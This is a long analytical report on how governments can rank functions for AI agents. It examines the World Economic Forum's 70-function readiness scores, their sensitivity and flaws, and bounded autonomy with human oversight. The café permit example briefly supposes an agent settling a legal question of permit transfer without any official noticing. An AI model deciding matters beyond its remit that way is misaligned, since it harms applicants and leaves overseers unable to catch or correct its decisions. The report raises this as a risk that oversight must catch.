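# Assessing government functions for AI agents, and limiting what the agents may decide without a human

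## What is being assessed, and why governments are assessing it now

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out several steps, using the databases and other tools its operator has connected to it. Agentic AI is the use of one or more agents across a whole workflow. Governments have begun to use agents to answer enquiries, issue certificates and prepare permits. These governments have to work out which of their activities suit an agent, and which decisions within those activities an official must still make.

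The main published attempt to sort the activities is the World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini. It ranks 70 government activities by how much an agent could contribute and how hard and risky it would be to deploy one.

### One permit renewal, three kinds of software

In an invented example, a café owner is renewing her yearly permit for pavement tables. She has turned the business into a limited company since last year, so the name on her insurance certificate no longer matches the name on the permit.

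A rule-based workflow tool follows a script that programmers wrote in advance. It checks, for example, that a form is complete, that the fee has arrived and that two names match. If the names don't match, the tool stops and puts the file in an officer's queue. An officer can predict what the tool will do, at least when it has few rules. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) warn that this predictability does not guarantee safety. Thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to keep in mind, and a rule that looks neutral can still discriminate. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment and so denies it to women on maternity leave.

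A chatbot that runs on a large language model (software that generates text from patterns in its training data) can explain to the owner why her renewal has stalled and what she should send, and it can draft the officer's letter. But a person still has to move the file to the next step.

An agent starts from a goal, such as getting the renewal decided. It finds the mismatch, searches the company register, finds that the new company took over the café in March, asks the owner for the one document still missing and recalculates the fee. Then it issues the permit, or passes the file to an officer with a recommendation. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and the agent may take different ones for the next applicant. This flexibility makes it useful for untidy cases, but it also means the agent could treat a question of law, such as whether a permit passes to a new legal owner at all, as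 a clerical matter and settle it without any official noticing. An agent that got this wrong would have issued a permit, whereas a chatbot would only have misinformed the owner.

The real systems the World Economic Forum describes are mostly more modest than this. Diia.AI, Ukraine's national assistant, lets a citizen ask for an income certificate in ordinary language and delivers the official document within minutes. It had issued more than 7,000 since its launch in September 2025. Germany's digital ministry has a system for construction permits that screens an application on the day it arrives, matches the facts to the relevant legal provisions and drafts a decision under human oversight. The ministry has deliberately limited the system's autonomy for now. Both accounts come from organisations reporting on their own projects, and neither involves an agent making a contested decision about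 someone's rights.

Many renewals don't need an agent. If nothing has changed since last year, the workflow tool can finish the case more cheaply and predictably, and the Forum accepts that simpler automation is sometimes better. Its comparison table also lists continuous learning as a feature of agents, but the café's renewal doesn't require any, and a licensing office might well prefer an agent whose behaviour doesn't change between audits.

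### What counts as a function

Each item in the ranking is a function, which the World Economic Forum uses to mean a recurring government activity that delivers a clear result and takes several connected workflows to get from the first step to the final decision. It does not mean a branch of an organisation, as in "the finance function". The café's renewal falls under the function "Authorization, licence issuance and suspension".

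The licensing department is broader than a function. It issues permits, but it also hires staff, answers complaints and buys software, so an instruction to "bring agents into licensing" doesn't specify which of those activities should change. A task, such as reading the expiry date off an insurance certificate, is much smaller than a function. Earlier AI tools could do such tasks well, but the gain is slight if the file then waits three weeks for the next step.

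A function is broader than a use case, which ties the activity to one setting, such as pavement permits in one city, with that city's forms and databases. The Forum argues that projects planned around use cases tend to end as custom pilots that no other agency can reuse, whereas what officials learn about licensing cafés should help them license taxis. This is plausible because both involve shared components such as identity checks, but it is still an expectation, since none of the report's four public-sector cases involves moving an agent from one agency's work to another's.

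Functions are also less self-contained than the definition suggests. The list of 70 has separate entries for application intake, document validation, identity verification, payment processing and eligibility assessment, and the café's renewal could involve all of them. The framework places document validation among the ten most suitable functions and eligibility assessment near the bottom, with licence issuance in between. An office that looks up licence issuance therefore also needs to know which other functions its own procedure contains. In the café's case, the difficult part is deciding whether the new company is entitled to the permit, which falls under the poorly rated eligibility assessment.

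### Four things called readiness

People use the word "readiness" for at least four different things, and a good result on one of them implies little about the rest.

A country's readiness is how far the state as a whole has moved its administration onto digital systems. The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index, for example, tracks the digital transformation of public sectors worldwide. Citing the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum observes that digitally advanced governments are progressing faster than the others, widening the gap. It adds that the advanced governments may also have complex old systems that are awkward to connect to an agent. A minister can use such an index to compare the country with its peers, but not to find out whether the licensing office in a particular town keeps its permits in a searchable database.

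Someone has to examine whether the organisation has the data, staff and systems to run an agent at all. The Capgemini Research Institute's *Data foundations for government* (2025) surveyed executives at 350 public bodies around the world on questions of this sort. Fewer than a quarter reported high maturity in any aspect of data readiness, and only 7% did so for data and AI skills. The organisations rated themselves, so these figures may well overstate their readiness.

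A function's readiness describes the work itself, regardless of who does it. The Forum's readiness score (potential minus complexity) is a global estimate by experts of whether a kind of activity is a sensible place to start using AI agents in a typical administration. A well-run office and a chaotic one therefore get the same score for licence issuance until someone adjusts it for local conditions.

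An office also needs to assess each system before it goes live, to decide whether that agent, with its permissions and the officials working with it, handles real cases well enough to be switched on. No index or ranking can settle this, because the answer depends on the particular agent and how it performs on live data. The Forum recommends pilots to answer this question, and sensibly argues that a pilot should produce a decision on whether to expand as well as a working system.

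The Forum's vocabulary makes the four easy to confuse. It calls its method a "government readiness framework", but the method scores functions, not governments. Its headline finding, that half of the 70 functions show medium to high readiness, does not mean that half of all governments are ready for agents, or that any one government is ready to hand over half of its work. A country could rank high on the World Bank's index, choose a function with an excellent score and still launch a faulty agent, such as one that accepts expired insurance certificates.

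### Bounded autonomy

After an office finds a suitable function and an agent that can perform it, the office must still decide how much the agent may do without a human. The World Economic Forum recommends what it calls bounded autonomy: a defined operating scope, explicit mechanisms for escalation to a human, and transparency around decisions.

In the café's case, the scope might include renewals where nothing has changed since last year and exclude all refusals. Escalation means handing a case to a human with the authority to decide it, so the change of company would go to a licensing officer rather than a helpdesk. Transparency would require a record of which registers the agent searched, which rule it applied and who made the final decision. The record would need to be clear enough for the owner to dispute the outcome.

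Human oversight can take two forms. With a human in the loop, an officer takes part directly in the key decisions, for example by approving each permit before it goes out. With a human on the loop, the agent issues permits itself while an officer supervises and can intervene. The second arrangement saves the officer more time, but some interventions will come after the permit has gone out and the owner has bought the tables. Several levels of autonomy lie between approving everything and approving nothing, and an office can choose a different one for each step of the same procedure.

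All this is easy to agree with, but the Forum gives little detail. It names the three parts in one sentence of its conclusion and elsewhere adds a few remarks on clear mandates, autonomy boundaries and ways to undo unintended actions. It does not explain how to set an agent's scope, how likely an agent must be to decide correctly before it acts alone, how many escalated files an officer can study properly in a day, or what the record must contain. The Forum offers the framework to help governments choose where to begin, and expects them to design the controls afterwards. Officials who adopt the ranking will get a list of candidates, but will still have to write the rules for running an agent.

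### Why governments are asking now

The wider idea of a state that runs on agents goes back to *The Agentic State*, a white paper of May 2025 (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025). It covered ten layers of government, from service delivery to procurement, and predicted a change as deep as the invention of the bureaucratic state in the 19th century. In its vision of the back office, agents decide most cases and escalate only the unusual ones. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues wrote that there was no established guide to adopting agents in government, and that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only starting to experiment. They left AI governance and safety largely outside the paper's scope. The Forum's report of the following year is in part a sequel. Manuel Kilian contributed to both, and the report keeps the phrase "agentic state" for a more cautious programme of disciplined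 deployment.

In April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would move half of its sectors and services to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government's own account of the announcement, the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the change. The announcement contains no rule for counting a service as converted, and officials whose performance reviews depend on the count have a reason to count generously.

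The meaning of "half" has since become less clear. In November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, gives the target as a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. A service in which an agent prepares files for an official could meet that wording but would hardly meet April's. Some of the difference may lie in translation, since The National's account of the same Cabinet meeting, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026), has "assistive AI" where WAM has "Agentic AI". Still, whether the goal is realistic depends on this distinction. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, argued in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets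 agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it counts AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones, but that problems of trust and accountability still constrain fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

The first large test will be similar to the café's renewal. Mira, a government assistant due in March 2027, will initially focus on issuing and renewing work permits and passports, as well as on health care and education, The National reported. Someone can lose their job because of an error over a work permit, which is much more serious than a café going without outdoor tables for a summer.

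Few other governments have set themselves a comparable goal, but interest is broad. In a Capgemini Research Institute survey of 350 public bodies, 90% planned to explore, pilot or implement agentic AI within two to three years: 39% meant to study feasibility, 45% were exploring pilots and 6% planned to scale up. The survey therefore shows interest but is poor evidence that deployment is imminent, especially since only 21% of the same bodies had piloted or deployed generative AI, the simpler technology. The answers are also fairly old for this field, as Capgemini collected them in December 2024 and January 2025.

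Capgemini, which helped to write the framework, has a commercial interest in government adoption of AI. It sells consulting and technology services to governments that adopt AI, and the framework recommends one of Capgemini's own methods, ESOAR, for simplifying a workflow before an agent takes it over. The World Economic Forum nevertheless includes in the framework an unfavourable forecast by the research firm Gartner, which expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate control of risks.

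## Scoring government functions: the 70-function framework step by step

To repeat the World Economic Forum's ranking, an office lists its functions, gives each one nine scores between 1 and 4, combines them into a single readiness score and compares the result with two cut-off values. The arithmetic fits in a small spreadsheet, but assigning the nine scores is harder because experts reached them through judgement and discussion rather than by measuring agents at work.

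### Choosing the 70 functions

The project team first looked for an existing list. The United Nations has a Classification of the Functions of Government, which sorts government activity by what the money is spent on. The US Department of Labor maintains O*NET, a database of occupations and the skills they require. Neither describes how a piece of work gets from an application to a decision, so the team drew up its own catalogue with officials and subject specialists from several countries.

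To be listed, an activity had to contain at least one complete workflow with clear inputs and outputs. It had to take place regularly and in many countries, regardless of how they organise their ministries. It also had to be significant, meaning that it substantially affected citizens, fulfilled a legal mandate or supported other government functions. Managing appointments easily meets these criteria. Archiving is also on the list, presumably because the law requires it and other work depends on it. A one-off rewrite of the tax code would not qualify because it doesn't recur.

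The 70 functions fall into nine categories. The largest is public services, with 15 functions, including benefit calculation, licence issuance and complaint handling. Another 25 functions are internal support work, such as managing contracts, recruiting staff and running computer systems. The Forum did not try to classify everything a government does, and the list omits some of the most familiar public work, such as teaching classes, treating patients and patrolling streets.

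### The nine scores

Three of the nine scores measure potential, meaning how well agents could perform the function and how much public value that would bring. "Potential for automation" is high when clear rules govern the work, and low when it needs human judgement, discretion or someone's physical presence. "Agent requirement" is high when the work involves coordinating several steps, taking account of context and adapting along the way. It should be low if simpler software would do the job. "Volume and impact" is high when the function occurs very often or is strategically important.

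Automation potential and agent requirement partly conflict. Multiplying a fee by a fixed rate is easy to automate but too simple to need an agent. A function gets top marks on both only if it follows clear rules and takes many steps. Cybersecurity monitoring (watching networks for signs of attack) got the maximum on all three potential scores.

The other six scores measure complexity, so a high number is bad. The "data type and quality" score is easy to misread, because a 4 means the data are poor.

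Three of the six cover implementation challenges:

- **Data type and quality:** are the data structured, standardised and accessible, or are they scattered, inconsistent or still on paper?
- **Technical integration complexity:** how many systems and agencies does the agent have to connect to? A licensing office that keeps everything in one database would score lower than one that must also query the tax authority and the fire service.
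- **Internal resistance:** are staff and managers likely to oppose the change, for example because they fear for their jobs or distrust automation?

The remaining three cover risk and ethical impact:

- **Ethical threat:** could automation introduce bias or widen existing disparities? Decisions about vulnerable people score higher.
- **Error consequence and function criticality:** how bad would a mistake be, and could the office reverse it? The range runs from a minor delay to irreversible harm.
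- **Privacy and data issues:** how sensitive is the information, and what rules apply to it? Health and biometric data score high.

A team of specialists in agentic AI and public-sector operations scored all 70 functions, and practitioners then reviewed the results and reconciled differences. The scorers used a detailed coding scheme, but the report prints only a short description of each criterion. An office that repeats the exercise must therefore write its own definitions of each score, such as a 2 or a 3 on internal resistance. It should do this before anyone starts scoring, so that departments don't use the same score to mean different things.

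The method also assumes that the steps on each scale are the same size. On the error consequence scale, for example, moving from 1 to 2 has to count as much as moving from 3 to 4, or the averages don't mean much.

### Combining the scores

The Forum's formulas are:

- Potential = the average of the three potential scores
- Implementation challenges = the average of the scores for data, integration and resistance
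- Risk and ethical impact = the average of the scores for ethics, errors and privacy
- Complexity = the average of implementation challenges and risk
- Readiness = potential − complexity

A readiness score above 1.5 is high, a score from 1.0 to 1.5 inclusive is medium, and a score below 1.0 is low. The report's table gives potential, implementation challenges and risk for every function but leaves out complexity and readiness, so readers have to calculate those. The table below gives the calculated values for licence issuance, which covers the café's permit, and three other functions.

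| Function | Potential | Implementation challenges | Risk and ethical impact | Complexity | Readiness | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity monitoring | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 2.17 | High |
| Benefit calculation and distribution | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 1.50 | Medium |
| Authorization, licence issuance and suspension | 3.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | Medium |
| Eligibility assessment and verification | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 3.17 | −0.17 | Low |

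For cybersecurity monitoring, complexity is the average of 1.00 for implementation and 2.67 for risk, or 1.83. Subtracting this from a potential of 4.00 leaves 2.17, which ties for the best score on the list. The function comes first because it has the maximum potential and the easiest possible implementation. It is not especially safe, with a higher risk score than benefit calculation, and the Forum warns against treating even the top functions as low-stakes.

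Benefit calculation has the same complexity, 1.83, but less potential, so it scores exactly 1.50. That puts it in the medium area, because only a score above 1.5 counts as high.

Eligibility assessment has nearly as much potential as benefit calculation (3.00 against 3.33), but its complexity is 3.17, so its readiness is slightly negative. Most of the readiness gap between the two functions comes from complexity, because eligibility assessment scores 1.33 points worse on each of implementation challenges and risk. A benefit claim usually involves both functions, since an official decides whether someone qualifies and then works out how much to pay. Under the framework, the calculation is a reasonable candidate for an agent, but the entitlement decision is a poor one.

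The formulas also give each potential criterion twice the weight of each complexity criterion. Each half of the complexity score averages three numbers, so complexity is the average of all six. One extra point on a potential criterion therefore raises readiness by a third of a point, while one extra point on a complexity criterion lowers it by a sixth. If an office raises the volume and impact score from 2 to 3, that cancels out a rise in error consequence from 2 to 4.

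The report doesn't include the nine underlying scores, but a reader can deduce some of them. The published averages are all multiples of a third, which suggests that the experts gave whole numbers. If they did, the 1.00 for implementation challenges in cybersecurity monitoring must come from three 1s, and the 3.67 for risk in eligibility assessment from two 4s and a 3. The 2.33 for risk in benefit calculation could mean moderate concern on all three criteria (3, 2 and 2) or serious concern about just one (4, 2 and 1). An office can't tell from the table whether the experts worried about privacy, unfairness or costly mistakes.

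Anyone who recalculates the ranking should use fractions, because rounding can put a function in the wrong area. The published figures for revenue collection are 3.33, 1.67 and 3.00. These decimals give a readiness of 0.995, which would count as low. Exact thirds give 1.0, so the report is correct to list the function as medium.

An office that rescores functions should also use the fixed cut-offs, not percentages. The main text of the report describes the areas as the top 14%, the next 36% and the bottom 50% of functions. Those percentages match the cut-offs for the published scores, but if an office applied them to its own scores, half of its functions would count as low however much conditions improved.

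### Where the functions land

Ten functions come out as high, 25 as medium and 35 as low. Counting the published scores by category gives this distribution:

| Category | High | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 3 | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| IT infrastructure and data governance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Citizen communication and interaction | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Operations and resources | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
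| Organisation and workforce | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Policy planning and strategy | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Security and risk response | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Policy execution | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Compliance and oversight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All functions | 10 | 25 | 35 | 70 |

Most functions in the high area involve monitoring, presenting or organising information. Cybersecurity monitoring, public information and systems performance monitoring share the top score of 2.17, followed by appointment management at 2.00. The other six score 1.67 and include document validation, financial monitoring and, more surprisingly given the money at stake, preparing and awarding tenders. The Forum considers all ten suitable for early deployment with robust safeguards.

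Medium functions need more preparation, and the kind depends on why they did not rate higher. Some have moderate potential and low complexity, such as monitoring how well government communications work (2.67 for potential and 1.50 for complexity). The Forum suggests starting with conventional automation for these and adding agent features in small steps. Others, such as fraud detection (3.67 and 2.33), have high potential but are harder to deploy. They need investment in data, systems and risk controls before an agent can work at scale.

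Nine of the 12 functions in the two policy categories are in the low area. Policy work depends on interpretation and negotiation, and much of the relevant information is fragmented or qualitative. Security scores vary widely. Watching for cyberattacks ranks first, while responding to one scores only 0.33 because it is harder to implement and a mistake can do severe damage. Employee performance management ranks last, at −1.50.

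A complex function can fall in the low area even if its potential is high. Running a government's service communication channels and preparing tenders both score 3.67 for potential, but running the channels scores 2.83 for complexity, compared with 2.00 for preparing tenders, and falls in the low area. That rating applies to the function as a whole. Parts of it may still suit an agent, and the Forum allows for targeted pilots of those parts.

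The report's table is a better guide than its text where the two disagree. The text puts two-thirds of the 15 public services functions in the high area, but the table puts only three there and seven in the medium area, which together make two-thirds. The text also discusses data quality assurance as a high-readiness function, although its score is 1.00. It uses eligibility decisions to illustrate the medium area, although eligibility assessment ranks 61st.

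Some later accounts overstate the finding that half of the functions show medium or high readiness. The trade press article *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, from PYMNTS, describes half as "ready for agentic AI deployment now", but only the ten high-readiness functions, or one in seven, come close to that description. Capgemini's *Why is agentic AI the focus of our latest GovTech collaboration?* quotes Kelly Ommundsen, who heads digital inclusion at the World Economic Forum, as saying that nearly half are high-impact and achievable in the near term. This is also too optimistic about the medium-readiness functions, which the report considers less likely to have transformative effects soon.

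Some of the publicity features functions that scored badly. *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* (Ommundsen, 2026) opens with a citizen who applies for housing benefit on a Sunday evening. By Monday morning, three agencies have assessed her eligibility and her application has been approved, without any official logging in. This would require eligibility assessment and inter-agency service orchestration, which rank 61st and 64th of the 70 functions. The article then recommends starting with high-readiness functions, which is better advice than starting with the ones in its opening example.

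### Counting transactions and routine steps

An office could also start by finding out where most of its repetitive work is. Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, did this for central government two years before the Forum's report. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* counted transactions. A transaction, such as an application for a driving licence, is a digitally recorded exchange of information, money, permission, goods or services between a government body and a person or business.

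The researchers took 377 services, run by 57 central government organisations, from a list that civil servants maintain. They found transaction volumes for 118 of these, mostly in government performance data that stopped in 2017. For the rest, they estimated the volume from the type of service and the number of visits to its web page, using a statistical model that explained about 81% of the variation. The total came to about 965 million transactions a year. Services with known volumes accounted for 866 million of these, so only about a tenth of the total was estimated.

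Most of these transactions involve no official. One service, which lets people check whether a vehicle is taxed, accounted for more than 600 million of them. Straub and colleagues therefore separated services that only provide information from those that require a bureaucratic decision. They identified 201 decision-based services, which handled about 143 million transactions a year, or 15% of the total.

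They then estimated how much of the work in each decision-based service was routine. At least one researcher read the service's web page and guidance, followed the application process and inferred what officials would have to do. The researcher matched these steps to standard task descriptions from an international classification of occupations. A typical service had about seven tasks, most commonly recording information, checking its accuracy and filing documents.

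Each task counted as routine or non-routine, and a service's score was the share of its tasks that were routine. The reasoning, from labour economics, is that routine tasks are easier to automate because they are easier to express as explicit rules. A service counted as highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. Of the 201 services, 149 met this threshold, and they handled 84% of the decision-based transactions. Driving and education services scored highest. Benefits, childcare and national security scored lowest, and appeals against immigration decisions were among the least automatable services.

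The paper's best-known figure is a saving of about 1,200 years of work annually. Some 84% of 143 million transactions is about 120 million, and saving one minute on each would free 2 million hours. A full-time employee in the UK works roughly 1,700 hours a year, so that is about 1,200 years of work. The one-minute saving is an illustration. Straub and colleagues did not test any software and had no data on how much of this work was already automated.

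These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the volume data is about a decade old, and the link between routine work and automation has weakened since the economists proposed it. The researchers saw this themselves when they examined 20 of the less routine services and judged that generative AI had medium potential in 14 and high potential in one. Their method also gave every task equal weight, although filing a document may take seconds and checking a claim an hour. *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the institute, used data on how public employees spend their time to match their activities with what generative AI can do.

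### What each method leaves out

The Turing figure of 84% and the Forum's 50% measure different aspects of how much government work AI could take on. The Turing figure is a share of transactions, so a single busy service can change it considerably. The Forum's figure is a share of functions, with archiving counted as much as paying benefits.

The main advantage of the Turing approach is that it accounts for volume. The Forum includes volume in only one of its nine scores, together with strategic importance, and the published table doesn't show that score separately. An office can learn from the framework that document validation is a good candidate, but not whether it validates 200 documents a year or 2 million, or how many hours an agent would save.

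The Turing method does not measure harm. It counts a routine step in renewing a driving licence the same as a routine step in deciding whether a disabled person gets support, although a mistake in the second could be far worse. It also does not score bias, privacy or the difficulty of connecting old databases. The ranking shows where a lot of routine work could be saved, but an office that relied on it alone could choose a busy, rule-bound service in which errors do serious harm.

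Each method also leaves out work that the other includes. Straub and colleagues studied only services for citizens and businesses, so their count excludes cybersecurity monitoring, tenders and most of the other internal functions in the Forum's top ten. They also excluded public information services because they considered most of them largely automated already, whereas the Forum ranks public information joint first. An office that already has a good website should ask what an agent would add to it.

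The Turing count also covers only transactions that start a service, which is a more serious omission for many offices. It includes about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, but none of the continuing work on nearly 1.4 million existing claims. It therefore leaves out recalculating an award after a change of circumstances, which is the kind of frequent, rule-based work an office might want to give to an agent.

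The two studies do agree on the best unit for planning. Straub and colleagues could match fewer than a third of the services to past volume figures, partly because many had appeared or changed in the previous few years, for instance after Brexit and the pandemic. They concluded that governments should focus automation on general procedures, since individual services may not last. This is close to the Forum's argument for functions. Functions also let governments separate the parts of a service that carry different risks. Benefits did poorly as a topic in the Turing study, but an office that scores functions can consider automating the calculation of a benefit without committing itself to automating decisions about who qualifies.

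The methods work better together. An office could use the readiness scores to find functions with manageable risks, then check how many cases each one handles and how much staff time they take. A function with a score of 1.33 and 100,000 cases a year may deserve attention before one with a score of 2.00 and 500 cases.

Finland is the first country to test the function-based model nationally, according to *Towards Agentic State*, an announcement by the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra. The study, *First Moves*, launched in September 2026 and maps more than 23,000 instances of the 70 functions across 109 public organisations. That averages about three instances of each function per organisation, which suggests that much of the same work recurs even within a single body. The map shows where functions recur, but an office would still need to count its own cases to know how much work each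 function involves. The test isn't fully independent, since it comes from the Agentic State initiative, whose co-founder Manuel Kilian also worked on the Forum's framework.

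## Testing how much a readiness score can tell you

Document validation has a readiness score of 1.67, and licence issuance has a score of 1.33. An office that took the ranking literally would give document validation to an agent now and delay doing the same for licence issuance. Whether a gap of a third of a point justifies that decision depends on how easily the scores could have come out differently.

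Statisticians call a readiness score a composite indicator because a formula combines several measures into one number. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) advises varying the debatable choices, such as the weights and the formula, to see whether the results hold. The World Economic Forum's report doesn't include such a test, but its table is detailed enough for an outsider to run several. The results below are calculated from that table, using exact thirds and assuming that the experts gave whole-number scores. The Forum has not published these results.

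### Changing one score by one point

Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether staff resistance to an agent deserves a 2 or a 3. That one-point difference would change the readiness score by about 0.17, and a one-point difference on a criterion for potential would change it by about 0.33. The medium area contains only four possible scores (1.00, 1.17, 1.33 and 1.50), so a small disagreement can move a function into or out of it.

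| Readiness score | Number of functions | Area | Effect of changing one score by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 or 2.17 | 4 | High | None |
| 1.67 | 6 | High | Any worse score makes it medium |
| 1.50 | 2 | Medium | Any better score makes it high |
| 1.33 | 10 | Medium | A better potential score makes it high |
| 1.17 | 5 | Medium | A worse potential score makes it low |
| 1.00 | 8 | Medium | Any worse score makes it low |
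| 0.83 | 7 | Low | Any better score makes it medium |
| 0.67 | 3 | Low | A better potential score makes it medium |
| 0.50 or less | 25 | Low | None |

A one-point change in score would move 41 of the 70 functions to a different area. They are six of the ten high functions, all 25 medium ones and ten of the low ones. If only the complexity scores can change, the number falls to 23.

How many of these 41 functions, if any, are in the wrong area depends on how often the experts' scores are off, which nobody outside the project knows. For illustration, suppose each of the nine scores has a 10% chance of being one point too high and a 10% chance of being one point too low (where the scale leaves room), and that the errors are independent. Each of the six functions at 1.67 would then have about a 45% chance of belonging in a lower area. For appointment management, at 2.00, the chance would be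 about 12%, and for the three functions tied for first place, about 5%. An office can therefore put some trust in the top four, but the other six are hard to tell apart from the better medium functions.

The 70 functions share only 18 different readiness scores, so their position numbers imply even more precision than the scores do. Ten functions tie at 1.33, including fraud detection, which the report lists 13th, and employee onboarding, which it lists 22nd. The nine places between them are not a reason to prefer one to the other.

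### Moving the cut-off

The finding that half of all functions show medium to high readiness depends heavily on the lower cut-off. Eight functions, including identity verification, application intake and revenue collection, score exactly 1.0 and qualify only because the Forum includes 1.0 itself. If the Forum required a score above 1.0, 27 of the 70 functions (39%) would qualify. If it lowered the cut-off to 0.83, the share would rise to 60%.

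Unlike the lower cut-off, the upper one excludes functions that score exactly on it, so benefit calculation and case tracking, both at 1.5, fall outside the high area. If the Forum included them, there would be 12 functions in that area instead of ten.

According to the methodology, the cut-offs reflect expert consensus on meaningful differences in readiness. The methodology doesn't mention any alternatives the experts considered, or any evidence that functions scoring above 1.0 go better in practice than those below. Any cut-off will have cases close to it, and this one is no worse than most. But "half" is a weak basis for a national target, because moving the cut-off by a sixth of a point could change the share to 39% or 60%.

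Progress also looks slower than the headline suggests. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reviews how governments use AI of all kinds, and finds that a high proportion of these uses are experiments and pilots. It lists skills gaps, poor access to good data and aversion to risk among the obstacles common to all government functions. A ranking of functions can't show an obstacle that affects them all. For example, an office without anyone who can run an agent will struggle with both document validation and crisis response.

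### When strengths cancel out risks

In the Forum's formula, an extra point of potential cancels an extra point of complexity, even though the Forum says that "high potential does not offset high complexity".

Fraud detection, for example, has a risk score of 3.00, higher than that of any function in the high-readiness area, but its potential of 3.67 brings its readiness to 1.33, which puts it in the medium area. With the same risks and a potential of 3.00, it would score 0.67 and count as low. The additional potential makes an agent more attractive to the office but doesn't help a person whom the agent wrongly accuses.

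Ratings also cancel out within the complexity score, where easy implementation can offset high risk. This is why cybersecurity monitoring does so well despite a risk score of 2.67. Tidy data and simple connections similarly help payment processing, identity verification and access control. But a wrong payment causes the same hardship however tidy the database is. If anything, easy installation lets an office put a dangerous agent into service sooner.

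The OECD's handbook calls this compensability: a surplus on one measure can make up for a deficit on another. Any formula that adds or averages measures allows it. This is sometimes reasonable, as when a shopper accepts a slower car because it is cheaper. The handbook recommends other methods when the goals are very different and equally legitimate, and a gain on one therefore should not excuse a loss on another. It also warns that a composite score can hide serious failings in some dimensions if its construction isn't transparent. Public value and harm to individuals are strong candidates for separate treatment, because the people who benefit from a faster service are often not the ones its errors hurt.

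The simplest remedy is a veto, in which an office sets a limit on the risk score and drops any function that reaches it, however high its potential. A limit of 3.00 removes fraud detection and revenue collection from the 35 high and medium functions. Lowering the limit to 2.67 also removes payment processing, identity verification, access control and cybersecurity monitoring, which is first on the Forum's list.

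Another remedy is to base the complexity score on the worse of implementation and risk instead of their average. Neither can then offset the other, although potential can still offset either. Of the original 35 functions, only five stay high under this rule, while 22 are medium and eight become low. Because the rule can only lower scores, and the Forum chose its cut-offs for averages, the total matters less than which functions move.

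The table below applies these tests to the ten high functions.

| Function | Stays high if one score gets worse by a point | Passes a risk veto at 2.67 | Stays high if the worse half of complexity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity monitoring | Yes | No | No |
| Public information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems performance monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appointment management | Yes | Yes | Yes |
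| Threat intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tender preparation and awarding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document validation | No | Yes | No |
| Transparency reporting | No | Yes | No |
| Financial performance monitoring | No | Yes | No |
| Document life cycle management | No | Yes | No |

Public information, systems performance monitoring and appointment management pass all three tests, so they are the safest choices in the ranking. Benefit calculation stays in the medium area throughout, but only barely, because its readiness falls from 1.50 to exactly 1.00 if the worse half of its complexity counts.

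A veto also has weaknesses, because the risk score describes the function without specifying what the agent may do. Cybersecurity monitoring, for example, would include both an agent that watches a network and alerts an engineer and one that shuts down servers, though the first can do much less damage. Tight limits on the agent could make a risky function acceptable. An office should therefore require a closer look and a named person's approval before using agents for a vetoed function, rather than ruling them out permanently.

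The veto can also miss a serious risk, because the risk score is an average of three scores. Document validation's 2.00 could include a 4 on ethics, errors or privacy. Seven of the ten high functions have averages that could include a 4 on at least one kind of risk. The averages for the other three, systems performance monitoring, appointment management and transparency reporting, are too low for that. A good veto would apply to each of the three risk scores separately, but an office can't do this with the published figures, so it has to score the risks itself.

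The formula also leaves out a risk of high volume. A function that occurs very often gets a higher potential score because an agent would save more work. But if the agent applies a rule wrongly in such a function, it will harm more people before anyone notices.

### Why risk grids mislead

The framework's readiness map plots potential against complexity and divides the space into three areas. It resembles a risk matrix, a grid on which an organisation places each hazard by how likely and how severe it is, usually with green, amber and red zones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that these grids are popular when there is little or no data, as is the case with agents in government. It credits the risk analyst Anthony Cox with showing that they can be so misleading that choosing at random would be better.

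Suppose a payments office counts a hazard as likely if it has more than a 50% chance of happening this year, and as severe if it would cost more than £1 million. Hazard A has a 45% chance of costing £900,000, so it is neither likely nor severe and gets the lowest rating. Hazard B has a 55% chance of costing £100,000, so it is likely but not severe and gets a higher rating. The office will therefore deal with B first, even though the expected loss from A is £405,000, more than seven times the £55,000 expected from B. If most of the office's hazards follow this pattern, with the likely ones cheap and the unlikely ones expensive, the grid will often put them in the wrong order and do worse than ranking them at random.

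The error comes from sorting a wide range of values into a few categories, which a scale from 1 to 4 also does. Two functions that score 3 for error consequence might differ greatly in how much harm a mistake would do, but the Forum's formula would use the same number for both.

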